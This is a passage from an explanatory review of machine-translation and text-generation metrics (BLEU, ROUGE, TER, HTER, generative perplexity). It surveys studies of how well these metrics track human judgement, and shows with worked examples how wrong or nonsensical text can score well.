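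They then compared Systran, a system built on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems, one of them trained on only 1/64 of the available text so that its BLEU would be slightly above Systran's. Three judges rated translations of 300 French sentences, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems of the same kind, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways.

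In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements from 34 papers. He adapted a standard that medical researchers use to judge whether a laboratory measurement can stand in for a patient's health, and counted correlations of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium and anything less as low. Most correlations were medium or high when researchers compared whole translation systems, but they were poor for single translations. For text generation outside translation, they were poor whether researchers compared whole systems or single texts.

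Reiter found that BLEU's correlation with human judgments varied widely even between cases that should have been alike. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, published correlations for English-to-German news translation every year from 2007 to 2016. They ranged from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013, then fell to 0.22 the next year. The type of correlation changed in 2014, but that can't explain swings of this size in the earlier years. It is therefore hard to predict whether BLEU will agree with human judges in a new setting. Reiter recommended using it to weed out weak ideas during development, not as the main evidence for a scientific claim. He also noted that only one of the papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people did a task using the output, and all of its correlations were low or negative.

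*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) offers one explanation for correlations that look too good. A Pearson correlation can depend heavily on an outlier, a system far better or worse than the rest. Mathur and colleagues recalculated the correlations for systems entered at WMT in 2019 after removing those whose human scores lay far from the median. For English-to-Kazakh, removing two of 11 systems cut the correlation for BLEU from 0.85 to 0.58. For English-to-German, removing two of 22 cut it from 0.97 to 0.81. Removing an outlier can also raise the correlation if the metric misjudged that system, as with Gujarati-to-English, where the correlation for BLEU rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

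Mathur and colleagues also tested the common suspicion that BLEU fails for the strongest systems. On German-to-English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the judges' ratings of the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 for the top four. Such a large change from swapping one system suggests that four similar systems are too few for a meaningful correlation. Mathur and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from the data whether BLEU gets worse as systems get better.

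Developers usually need to know whether one system is better than another, so Mathur and colleagues compared 1,362 pairs of systems. Most published work reported gains of one or two BLEU points, and a gain of that size matched a real improvement in human judges' ratings only about half the time. About a quarter of the pairs that differed by three to five points were of similar quality. When the difference in BLEU was not significant, the judges still preferred one system in half the pairs. Some newer metrics were wrong less often, including chrF, which compares runs of characters instead of words.

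### Better references

Some of these errors come from the reference, not the formula. Human translators tend to follow the word order and phrasing of the source, which produces a style called translationese. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020), Freitag, Grangier and Caswell suspected that such references favour systems that write in the same style. They asked linguists to rewrite the WMT 2019 English-to-German references as thoroughly as possible without changing their meaning.

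The BLEU of the system that judges ranked first fell from 43.6 to 15.1, because its translations now shared far fewer phrases with the reference. Across all 22 systems, however, BLEU's agreement with the judges improved. Freitag and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Tau rose from 0.72 to 0.79, and on the 2018 data it rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

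The difference may come from which phrases matched. With the original references, the four-token sequence that matched most often in the top system's output was the German for ", he said.", with 28 matches. With the rewritten references, the most frequent matches had more content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". Rewriting the references also corrected BLEU's ranking of three systems that Freitag and colleagues built. Judges rated the systems 84.5, 86.1 and 87.8 out of 100. Their BLEU scores were 39.4, 34.6 and 37.9 with the original references, which put the worst system first. With the rewritten references, the scores were 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, which matched the judges' order, though by very small margins.

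Freitag and colleagues found that using several references at once did not improve BLEU's agreement with the judges. A second translator may well write in the same style as the first, and rewritten references add few matches beyond those from ordinary ones. The references that readers rated most accurate did not always work best either. The rewritten WMT references made BLEU more reliable than the originals did, although their average rating was lower (81.8 against 85.3). A higher BLEU score is therefore not evidence of a better test, and scores that use different references are not comparable. Papineni and colleagues had already warned against such comparisons, since the same human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

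### Why studies of ROUGE disagree

Later work on ROUGE has not settled which version to use. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how well automatic metrics follow human judgement. On one set of news summaries, ROUGE-1 agreed least with human judges and ROUGE-4 agreed most. ROUGE-3 did well on summaries of scientific articles, and ROUGE-1 did best on another dataset. For summaries of meetings, the correlation between ROUGE and human ratings was low. Researchers also disagree about whether automatic metrics follow ratings of content or ratings of fluency more closely.

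Oliva and colleagues trace the inconsistency to several features of the studies, including the references, the expertise of the judges, the quality of the systems and whether researchers score single texts or whole systems. For summaries written by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, correlations with human ratings varied strongly with the reference. Replacing the reference summaries with new ones by freelance writers improved the correlation between ROUGE-L and ratings of faithfulness, which is how accurately a summary reflects its source. Other work on GPT-3 found that people preferred its summaries, while metrics that use references ranked them low. The better summaries scored lower because the references were different in style or worse.

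Some correlations may still be useful despite these conflicting results, but a high correlation on one task is weak support for using the same score on another, especially when moving from translation or news summaries to long-form answers. Oliva and colleagues recommend choosing and testing metrics for each task. The newer LLM judges usually correlate with human ratings better than overlap scores do, but their correlations also vary between tasks.

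### Tokenisers, settings and software versions

Two programs can give the same text different BLEU scores if they split it into words differently. Suppose the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and a program splits text only at spaces. It then treats "Canberra." and "Canberra" as different words, so the correct sentence without its full stop scores 0.76, the same as "The capital of Australia is Sydney." If the program treats the full stop as a separate token, the correct sentence without its full stop scores 0.85 and the Sydney sentence scores 0.64.

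Matt Post introduced the program sacreBLEU in 2018 to give researchers a standard version of BLEU. It processes text in a fixed way and prints a signature that records the settings. Freitag and colleagues' signature lists mixed case, one reference, the smoothing method, the test set, the tokeniser and version 1.4.2 of the software. The case setting can affect the score as much as the tokeniser. The original BLEU ignored case, but in mixed case "Water" at the start of the correct answer about ice does not match "water" at the end of the reference.

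How well BLEU correlates with human ratings can depend on the program used to compute it. Mathur and colleagues' data include results from sacreBLEU and another implementation on the same translations and human ratings. With outliers removed, the correlation for English-to-German was 0.81 with sacreBLEU and 0.42 with the other program. For English-to-Chinese, which had no outliers, sacreBLEU did worse, at 0.80 against 0.90. A correlation for BLEU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which program produced the scores.

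ROUGE scores also depend on whether stopwords are removed and whether recall or F1 is reported. Without the stopwords "the", "of" and "is", the reference about Australia has three words. The ROUGE-1 F1 of the Sydney sentence then falls from 0.83 to 0.67, and that of "Canberra" rises from 0.29 to 0.50. With the stopwords kept, reporting recall instead of F1 lowers the score of "Canberra" from 0.29 to 0.17. If a paper reports only "ROUGE", readers can't tell which of these settings it used.

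Many papers report BLEU or ROUGE scores without saying exactly how they calculated them. Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2022), in *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance*, examined results reported on 491 language benchmarks up to July 2020. A large fraction of the BLEU and ROUGE entries did not specify the version, and papers often gave a figure for "ROUGE-1" without stating whether it was precision, recall or F1. Blagec and colleagues recommend that papers name the exact version and publish any custom code. In 2023 Max Grusky reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that most of their scores could not be reproduced because the papers left out essential settings. Many had also used software with errors that produced incorrect scores.

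Other metrics could expose some of these problems, but many translation papers report only BLEU. Marie, Fujita and Rubino checked 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 by hand, according to the trade publication Slator. They found that 82.1% used BLEU as their only metric, according to Blagec and colleagues.

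## TER: how many edits separate a text from its reference

TER counts the edits needed to make a text identical to its reference, whereas BLEU and ROUGE count what the two share. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defined it for machine translation. Others in GALE, the research programme that introduced the measure, called it "translation error rate", after word error rate in speech recognition. Snover and colleagues preferred "edit" because the other name implied that this was the definitive measure of translation.

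### Counting the edits

TER allows four kinds of edit: inserting a word, deleting a word, substituting one word for another, and shifting a run of neighbouring words to another place. Each counts as one edit, and so does a shift, no matter how many words it moves or how far.

TER = smallest number of edits / average number of words in the references

When a text has several references, the program counts the edits to the closest one but divides by the average length of all the references. Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital letter counts as an edit. An exact match scores 0. Many papers multiply TER by 100.

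In an example from Snover and colleagues, the reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times". The translation is "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Moving "this week" takes one shift, turning "the Saudis" into "Saudi Arabia" takes two substitutions, and adding "American" takes one insertion. The TER is four edits divided by the reference's 13 words, or 0.31, although the translation is fluent and lacks only one detail. Without shifts, the translation would need six edits.

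The program first ignores shifts and finds the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions by dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Let D(i, j) be the cheapest way to turn the first i words of the text into the first j words of the reference. Then:

D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 and D(i−1, j−1) + m

The three options are deleting a word, inserting a word, and keeping or substituting one. Here m is 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if they differ. The program fills in a table of edit counts, and the last cell gives the count for the whole text.

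TER then finds the shift that most reduces the number of edits, makes it and counts it as one edit. It repeats this until no shift reduces the number further. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" starts four edits away from the reference "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Moving "Canberra" to the end leaves two edits, and moving "is" in front of "Canberra" leaves none. The two shifts count as two edits, which divided by the reference's six words gives a TER of 0.33.

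This is a greedy search. The program takes the best shift available at each step and never reconsiders it, so the result can be higher than the true minimum. Finding the true minimum with shifts allowed is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Snover and colleagues also allowed a shift only if it puts words exactly where the reference has them, and only if the words and their destination were both mismatched before the shift.

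### Scoring the four answers

The table gives TER for the same four answers as before, again without capital letters or punctuation.

| Answer | Edits | TER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney" (wrong) | 1 substitution | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| "Canberra" (right) | 5 insertions | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| "Ice floats because it is more dense than liquid water" (wrong) | 1 substitution | 1/10 = 0.10 |
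| "Water expands when it freezes so the solid weighs less per litre" (right) | 9 substitutions, 2 deletions | 11/10 = 1.10 |

Lower TER is better, so the wrong answers again score better than the correct explanation. The correct explanation even scores worse than an empty answer, which would need ten insertions and score 1.00. Shifts make TER less sensitive to word order than BLEU, but they also let nonsense score well. The scrambled answer "dense than liquid water more ice floats because it is" needs only three edits and scores 0.30.

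Only insertions and deletions change the number of words, so a text of c words and a reference of r words are at least |c − r| edits apart, and TER is at least |c − r| / r. An empty answer has a TER of 1, so any answer more than twice as long as its reference scores worse than an empty one, regardless of its content.

TER also has no upper limit. With "Canberra" as the reference, the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" needs five deletions and scores 5.0, while the one-word answer "Sydney" needs one substitution and scores 1.0. Shortening the reference, which helps with BLEU and ROUGE, can therefore give a short wrong answer a better TER score than a longer right one. Using both the word and the sentence as references solves this particular problem. Both right answers then score 0, while "Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" each score 0.29 (one edit over an average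 reference length of 3.5).

### Letting a person choose the reference

TER measures the distance to one particular wording. Snover and colleagues used human-targeted TER (HTER) to measure the distance to the nearest acceptable wording. An annotator reads the existing references and edits the system's output as little as possible until it is fluent and has the same meaning as the references. The program then counts the edits between the output and the edited version. It still divides by the average length of the original references, because annotators could otherwise lower the score by writing long versions.

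In HTER, a human annotator judges meaning and would leave "Canberra" and the correct explanation about ice unchanged, so both would score 0. The two wrong answers would each still need one word changed, so their scores would stay at 0.17 and 0.10. HTER puts the four answers in the right order, but it measures how much editing an answer needs, not how serious its mistakes are. A true ten-word answer with two spelling errors would score 0.20, worse than the false claim that ice is denser than water.

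Snover and colleagues tested the measures on two systems' English translations of 100 Arabic sentences. Two judges had rated each of the 200 translations for fluency and for adequacy (how much of the original meaning the translation keeps). The table shows the size of the Pearson correlation between each measure and the average rating. METEOR is a metric that matches words and their stems.

| Metric | One reference | Four references | One human-targeted reference |
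| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TER | 0.390 | 0.539 | 0.630 (HTER) |
| BLEU | 0.325 | 0.391 | 0.579 |
| METEOR | 0.493 | 0.550 | 0.602 |

HTER had the highest correlation, but using the human-targeted reference raised BLEU's correlation more than TER's. Much of the improvement therefore came from the annotators rather than from counting edits. HTER still accounted for only about 40% of the variation in ratings (0.630²). Because the ratings combined fluency with meaning, the test does not show whether TER tracks one or the other.

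The two judges' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.478, and Snover and colleagues concluded that HTER could substitute for subjective ratings. HTER correlated more strongly with the judges' average rating than the judges did with each other, partly because the average of two judges is steadier than either judge alone. When compared with each judge separately, HTER reached 0.506 and 0.575. TER with four references reached 0.461 and 0.466, about the same as the correlation between the judges.

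HTER takes three to seven minutes per sentence, and the score depends on who does the editing. The four annotators' average scores ranged from 29.9 to 36.4 edits per 100 words, even after they were trained to make as few edits as possible. Snover and colleagues thought HTER unsuitable for everyday development, where automatic TER would have to be used instead.

### Where researchers use TER now

TER is now rare in translation research generally but remains common in work on post-editing, in which a person or a program corrects a machine translation. Researchers there use the number of edits to estimate the work involved.

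HTER is a less certain guide to quality. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, asked 16 language-technology researchers and a group of four translators and linguists to correct French translations of scientific abstracts. On a scale of 0 to 100, average HTER was 10.5 for DeepL, 14.1 for Systran and 17.5 for eTranslation. Human annotators who marked the errors in a sample of the translations ranked the three systems in the same order.

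The scores of the two groups of editors are harder to interpret. The translators made far fewer changes to DeepL's output than the researchers did, with an HTER of 7.1 against 13.8. But in the 24 abstracts that both groups edited, the translators left 131 errors uncorrected and the researchers left 68. The researchers also replaced 99 correct passages with other correct wording, twice as many as the translators did. A low HTER can therefore mean that the translation was good or that the editor missed its errors, and a high one can include unnecessary changes.

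Optional changes can make up a large share of the edits. Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, compared English-to-Sinhala machine translations with professional corrections of them. TER was 7.9 for news and 25.0 for literature, and 59.2 for a weaker translation system. They used a language model to classify 200 of the literary corrections, and it labelled 49.5% as purely stylistic.

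Wijesiri and colleagues then trained small models to make the corrections. On the literary texts, one model's output had a TER of 25.85, slightly worse than the 24.98 for the unedited translations. They took this as evidence that the model's edits did harm on average. But if about half of the human edits were matters of taste, TER would also rise when the model made a different but equally good choice. They found the same pattern with BLEU and a character-based metric, but those scores also depend on the editor's wording, so they don't rule out this explanation.

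In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that translators liked a model's corrections of machine translations at least as much as human post-edits, even though the wording was very different. Three professional translators ranked versions of 886 English-to-Korean segments, with 1 as the best rank. Human post-edits had an average rank of 2.58. Corrections by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 2.39 when the model saw one segment at a time and 2.22 when it saw the whole document. Measured against the human post-edits, those corrections had TERs of 70.5 and 72.8, only slightly better than the 74.8 of the uncorrected machine translations.

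Kim and Kim found a use for TER's lack of an upper limit. Almost all the corrections they examined with a TER above 100, meaning more edits than the comparison text had words, contained fluent but irrelevant material. In one, a headline about female equality had become two sentences about the World Bank, with details from elsewhere in the document. COMET, a neural metric that estimates translation quality, still gave such cases a fairly high score of about 0.78. The threshold works for post-editing because a correction should be about as long as its draft. On a closed question with a one-word reference, it would also flag a correct answer written as a full sentence.

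The choice of reference can also favour one system over another. *LangMark* is a 2025 dataset of 206,983 corrected translations of marketing texts in seven languages. Linguists produced its references by correcting the output of an in-house translation system. For Italian, that system had a TER of 14.6, and Google Translate had 29.0. The real difference in quality is probably smaller, because the references kept much of the in-house system's phrasing.

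In ordinary translation research, TER mostly appears beside BLEU as a second measure. In *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation*, Singh, Boyshana and colleagues (2026) further trained a general translation model on court judgments in Mizo, a language of north-east India. TER fell from 77.8 to 65.7 and BLEU rose from 20.3 to 27.5. They also read the output for 230 test segments with legal terms. In seven, the model used a different Mizo word that was equally correct. In five, it used a word that changed the meaning, such as one for "troublemaker" instead of "accused". TER counts a one-word substitution as one edit whether or not it changes the meaning.

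### Answers to questions

No published study appears to have compared TER with human ratings of answers to questions. Its behavior on such answers is inferred from its formula, as in the worked examples above, and nobody has measured how often real answers have the same problems.

The nearest evidence on ratings comes from *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, in which crowdworkers rated 2,460 short descriptions of restaurants and hotels for informativeness, naturalness and quality. Programs had generated the descriptions from lists of facts. TER correlated more strongly with the ratings than any other word-based metric in five of the 18 combinations of system, dataset and rating, all for naturalness or quality, but its Spearman correlations there were only 0.12 to 0.20 in absolute value. TER would probably do worse on answers to open-ended questions, where no list of facts fixes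 what the text should say.

*Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (Devatine and Abraham, 2024) did use answers to questions, but it compared TER with editing time instead of ratings. A language model answered 200 accounting questions in French, and four experts each corrected all 200 answers, with reliable answers to consult. TER's Pearson correlation with editing time was 0.42, the weakest among the eight measures tested. The correlation was 0.62 in absolute value for both ROUGE-L and BLEU, and 0.68 for a count of character edits.

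The experts could paste in passages from the reliable answer, so Devatine and Abraham repeated the test with that answer added to the model's text. The correlation for TER fell to 0.28, again the weakest. Even a strong correlation would not have shown whether TER measures quality, since an expert may spend several minutes checking a tax rate and then change one digit.

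## Why the best score can go to predictable text

In the worked examples, wrong answers that kept the reference's wording scored better than correct answers worded differently. Generative perplexity avoids that problem because it uses no reference, but a system can lower it by writing predictable text that makes no sense. On open-ended questions, text that does not answer the question can also score as well on ROUGE as a real system's answer.

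### The argument for generative perplexity

*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) describes the usual intuition behind the belief that probable text is good text. The reasoning is that a language model trained on human text learns to give human writing a high probability, so text to which it gives a high probability is like human writing, and text like human writing is usually good.

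The evidence on held-out perplexity supports the premise about training, but it doesn't follow that the most probable text is like human writing. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, illustrate this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but the coin almost never produces it. A typical sequence has about 60 heads and 40 tails. The perplexity of 100 heads is 1/0.6, or 1.67, which is lower, and so better, than the typical sequence's 1.96.

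### Why less variety lowers the score

The logarithm of each kind of perplexity, which is the cross-entropy, is the sum of two quantities:

ln(held-out perplexity) = H(human text) + D(human text ‖ model)

ln(generative perplexity) = H(system's text) + D(system's text ‖ scoring model)

H is entropy, the average of −ln p over the texts that a source produces, where p is the probability that the source produces each one. It measures variety, and it is zero for a source that always produces the same text. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

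D(A ‖ B) = Σ A(x) × ln(A(x) / B(x))

The sum runs over all possible texts x, and the result is zero only if A and B are identical. For texts of many tokens, both quantities are divided by the number of tokens.

Held-out perplexity depends on the entropy of the human text, which is the same for every model tested on that text. Only the distance can vary, so a lower score always means that the model is closer to human text. Generative perplexity depends instead on the entropy of the tested system's output. The score can fall because the system has moved closer to the scoring model or because its output has become less varied, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

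Suppose only four texts are possible, each one token long, and the scoring model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| What the system writes | Entropy | Distance from the scoring model | Generative perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each text equally often | 1.39 | 0.12 | 4.52 |
| Each text as often as the scoring model predicts | 1.28 | 0 | 3.60 |
| Only the first two texts, equally often | 0.69 | 0.37 | 2.89 |
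| Only the first text | 0 | 0.92 | 2.50 |

A system that copies the scoring model's distribution exactly scores 3.60, while a system that always writes the first text scores 2.50. Always writing one text adds 0.92 of divergence from the scoring model but removes 1.28 of entropy, so their sum falls.

Held-out perplexity, by contrast, penalizes a model that puts too much probability on one text. If people write the four texts in those same proportions, a model that matches them has a held-out perplexity of 3.60, the lowest possible. A model that gives the first text a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has a held-out perplexity of 16.0, even though its own output has a generative perplexity of 2.56.

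Researchers still rely on generative perplexity when they cannot calculate held-out perplexity, as with most diffusion language models. These models start from fully masked or scrambled text and fill in many tokens at once. They can reach the same text by an enormous number of routes, so calculating the exact probability of a given human text is impractical. Researchers instead have the model write texts and then score those texts with another model, usually GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019.

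Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, showed how sensitive these scores are to variety. If the distance stays the same and entropy falls by 0.3 per token, generative perplexity falls by 26%. A developer can reduce entropy by lowering the temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable tokens more strongly. Small changes in temperature completely reversed the ranking of three diffusion models, although none of the settings produced obviously repetitive text.

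Pynadath and colleagues recommend testing each model at many temperatures and comparing the models' curves of perplexity against entropy. Even then, a model called Duo did best when they matched the entropy of human text, but one called CANDI did best when they matched the perplexity of human text.

### A word list that beats trained models

Franca and Tong (2026) proved in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that a system minimises generative perplexity by always writing the scoring model's most probable text. They then built four text generators to test whether nonsense could score well in practice. The generators needed no training and use only counts of tokens or phrases from a collection of human text.

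The simplest generator, Periodic, lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the text reaches 1,024 tokens. Its output begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of", "and" and "a". Mirror draws 512 tokens at random from the 5,000 most common, then copies them to make the second half of the text. Phrase bank strings together common five-token phrases. Top-64 draws every token independently from the 64 most common.

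The table compares these generators with human text and some of the trained models on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. GPT-2 Large scored 1,024 texts from each source.

| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| Periodic (untrained) | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
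| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| Autoregressive model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.047 | 0.925 |
| Mirror (untrained) | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank (untrained) | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |
| Top-64 (untrained) | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 |

The word list had a lower, and so better, generative perplexity than 11 of the 12 trained models, including an ordinary autoregressive model, which writes one token after another and scored 35.3. On LM1B, a collection of news sentences, a list of 64 tokens scored 29.4, while human text scored 56.9.

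The list probably scores well because a language model can predict a loop after seeing it once. If GPT-2 gave each of the first 400 tokens a probability of 1/2,000 and every later token a probability close to 1, the perplexity of the whole 1,024-token text would be 2,000^(400/1,024), or 19.5. For a 200-token list repeated to the same length, it would be 4.4. Franca and Tong's measurements for shorter lists ranged from 4.73 to 7.14, far better than for human text.

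Researchers already knew that repetition lowers generative perplexity, so they usually report unigram entropy with it. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) reports both, on the grounds that lower generative perplexity goes with greater perceived fluency but that repetitive text can also score low. Unigram entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its tokens:

unigram entropy = −Σ q × ln q

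Here q is each token's share of the text. Unigram entropy is 0 for a text that repeats one token and ln 400, or 5.99, for a text that uses 400 tokens equally often. The word list therefore has a higher unigram entropy than human text, although all 1,024 of its outputs are identical. This violates an assumption behind Pynadath and colleagues' curves, that unigram entropy ranks systems in the same order as their true variety.

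The safeguard works better against some of the other generators. The trained models have unigram entropies from 5.18 to 5.64. Phrase bank and Top-64 fall below that range, so a careful reader would be suspicious of both, but Mirror falls within it.

Self-BLEU is the average BLEU between a system's own outputs, so a high value means that they resemble one another. It detects the word list, which scores 1.000, but not Mirror, which scores almost the same as human text because it repeats itself within each output, not between outputs. MAUVE detects all four. It uses a language model's internal representations to compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, and a value near 1 means that the collections are very similar. The untrained generators scored at most 0.010, and the trained models scored at least 0.307.

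Franca and Tong also tried to fix generative perplexity by dividing it by the exponential of position-wise entropy, which measures how much the token at each position varies between outputs. This removed the word list's advantage, since its tokens never vary. But Mirror's second half varies between outputs as much as its first, and Mirror's adjusted score was better than that of any trained diffusion model.

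### What the judges made of the same texts

Franca and Tong asked four LLM judges to compare pairs of complete texts, and converted the results to Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one in a comparison. Nemotron-3-Ultra gave the word list the lowest rating, 679, against 1,681 for the autoregressive model and 2,553 for human text. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano also rated all four untrained generators below every trained model. The fourth judge, MiniMax-M3, did not pick a winner in 93% of comparisons, so its ratings are little use for comparing the texts.

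Nine people also compared texts, in a much smaller study. They read only the first 35 words of each text and made 300 usable choices, between 41 and 49 per source. Franca and Tong left out the untrained generators because their incoherence was obvious, so the human study tests only differences between trained models. Human text came third, behind the diffusion models ELF-M and Plaid. The short excerpts and few comparisons are a more likely explanation than the models writing better than people. The study also can't show whether a text stays coherent over 1,024 tokens.

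Generative perplexity's Spearman correlation with Nemotron's ratings was 0.90 across the 12 trained models, but 0.46 when the untrained generators were included. Franca and Tong recommend LLM judges over generative perplexity, partly because Nemotron's ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking. A calculation from their published figures gives almost the same correlation, 0.66, between generative perplexity and the human ranking.

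The most obvious exception among the trained models is CoBit-M. It had the best generative perplexity of the 12, but its outputs were very similar to one another, and people ranked it tenth of 13 sources, one of which was human text. With more sampling steps, its generative perplexity fell below that of human text, while its outputs moved further from human text on a separate measure.

### Scoring one text at a time

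An LLM judge that looks at single texts or pairs has the same problem with variety as perplexity, because a system that always writes its best text gets the best average. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, prove that this problem remains when researchers add a second score, such as unigram entropy alongside perplexity, and average each score over all the outputs. On a graph of the two scores, each possible output is a point, and a system's average lies among the points for its own outputs. The best trade-offs lie on the outer edge of the graph's possible averages, where every position is either a single output or a mixture of two. A system that alternates between two fluent documents with varied vocabulary can therefore match the best possible result.

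They instead show a judge eight outputs from one system together. The judge rates the quality of each and sorts them by content, which gives separate scores out of 10 for quality and diversity. Amin and colleagues used this method to compare two diffusion models, MDLM and DiDi-Instruct. DiDi-Instruct's perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times lower, and therefore better, in all eight comparisons. But the judge rated MDLM's quality higher in seven and equal in the other, and its diversity higher in all eight. DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible sentences, which are fluent and easy to predict.

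In another experiment by Amin and colleagues, lower perplexity did go with better text. They changed only MDLM's sampling settings, mainly by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9. With 256 sampling steps, generative perplexity fell from 115.5 to 28.1, while judged quality rose from 4.92 to 5.99 and diversity from 8.67 to 9.02. Unigram entropy fell from 5.66 to 5.13, which would normally suggest less varied text. Five LLM judges agreed that quality had improved at every number of steps tested, though no people rated the texts.

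### Very likely text is often dull

Work on how language models should choose words had already raised doubts about probable text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages using several methods of choosing words, and measured the perplexity of the continuations with the same model.

| How the model chose each token | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
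| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the most probable token (greedy) | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| The most probable sequence among several candidates (beam search) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| At random from the likeliest tokens that add up to 95% probability (nucleus sampling) | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| At random from all tokens, in proportion to probability | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Human text, for comparison | 12.38 | 0.28% |

The methods that search for the most probable text had by far the lowest perplexity, but they also repeated themselves the most. In one example, beam search began with a sentence about stranded whales and then kept repeating the same statistic about their numbers. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it occurs, so a model that has begun to repeat itself becomes more likely to continue. Unrestricted random sampling rarely looped but drifted into nonsense about "Bolivian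 Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues argued that good text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, not the lowest possible.

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" suggests that human text isn't the most probable text because people try not to state the obvious. A writer who made every word as predictable as possible would tell readers very little. If this explanation is right, training a larger model to predict the next word won't remove the problem.

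Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how the quality of generated text varies with its probability. Crowdworkers rated 100 GPT-2 continuations, each 30 tokens long and chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities, from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58, then fell. Assuming natural logarithms, that peak corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.

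In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the opening was a complaint about a company's phone menu. A gibberish continuation had a log-probability of −229 (a perplexity of about 2,000), a reasonable one had −86 (about 18), and one that simply repeated the complaint had −23 (about 2). They called the fall in quality at the highest likelihoods the "likelihood trap". Quality is hard to rate, however, and five crowdworkers who made the same comparisons agreed little, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.20.

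### Quality that peaks in between

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that very unlikely text is also bad. In their main study, which collected more than 38,000 paired ratings, unrestricted random sampling produced both the most varied and the worst text. A high perplexity can therefore be a useful warning, even if the lowest perplexity isn't the best target.

Meister and colleagues explain the peak with information theory, which defines the information in a text as its negative log-probability. They propose that natural-sounding text contains about as much information as the model's texts do on average, because text with too little is dull and text with too much is hard to follow. They tested this on stories and news summaries from several decoding methods. Five people rated each text from 0 to 7, and texts whose information was within one standard deviation of the model's average received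 significantly higher ratings than the rest.

This is good evidence that overly predictable text is worse. It is weak evidence about surprising text, because most decoding methods favour probable words, and fewer than 5% of the texts Meister and colleagues tested were less probable than the range they recommend. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) applies the same idea to single words and finds that human writers tend to choose words whose information is close to the average for that point in the text.

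Preferring the system whose perplexity is closest to that of human text, as Holtzman and colleagues suggested, would fix the problem with beam search but not with Franca and Tong's word list. The word list's generative perplexity of 19.6 is closer to the human figure of 17.1 than that of any trained model except CoBit-M.

The perplexity at which quality peaks also varies. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) fitted curves to the relationship between perplexity and quality in creative writing. On one set of stories, the peak lay beyond the range of the data in about half the cases (54% for human writing and 50% for models), meaning quality was still rising at the highest perplexities observed. For such stories, a target taken from ordinary web text would favour writing that is too predictable.

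Zhang and colleagues tried to use the peak to generate better text. Their method favoured probable continuations but discarded any above the log-probability at which ratings had started to fall. Raters liked its output least of all the methods tested. One reason may be that a single cutoff doesn't suit every opening. The cutoff removed almost none of the continuations for some openings and nearly half for others. In a separate test, raters compared pairs of texts with equal probability and clearly preferred those written at a temperature of 0.7 to those drawn directly from the model. Two texts with the same perplexity can therefore differ in quality.

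### Likely answers and right answers

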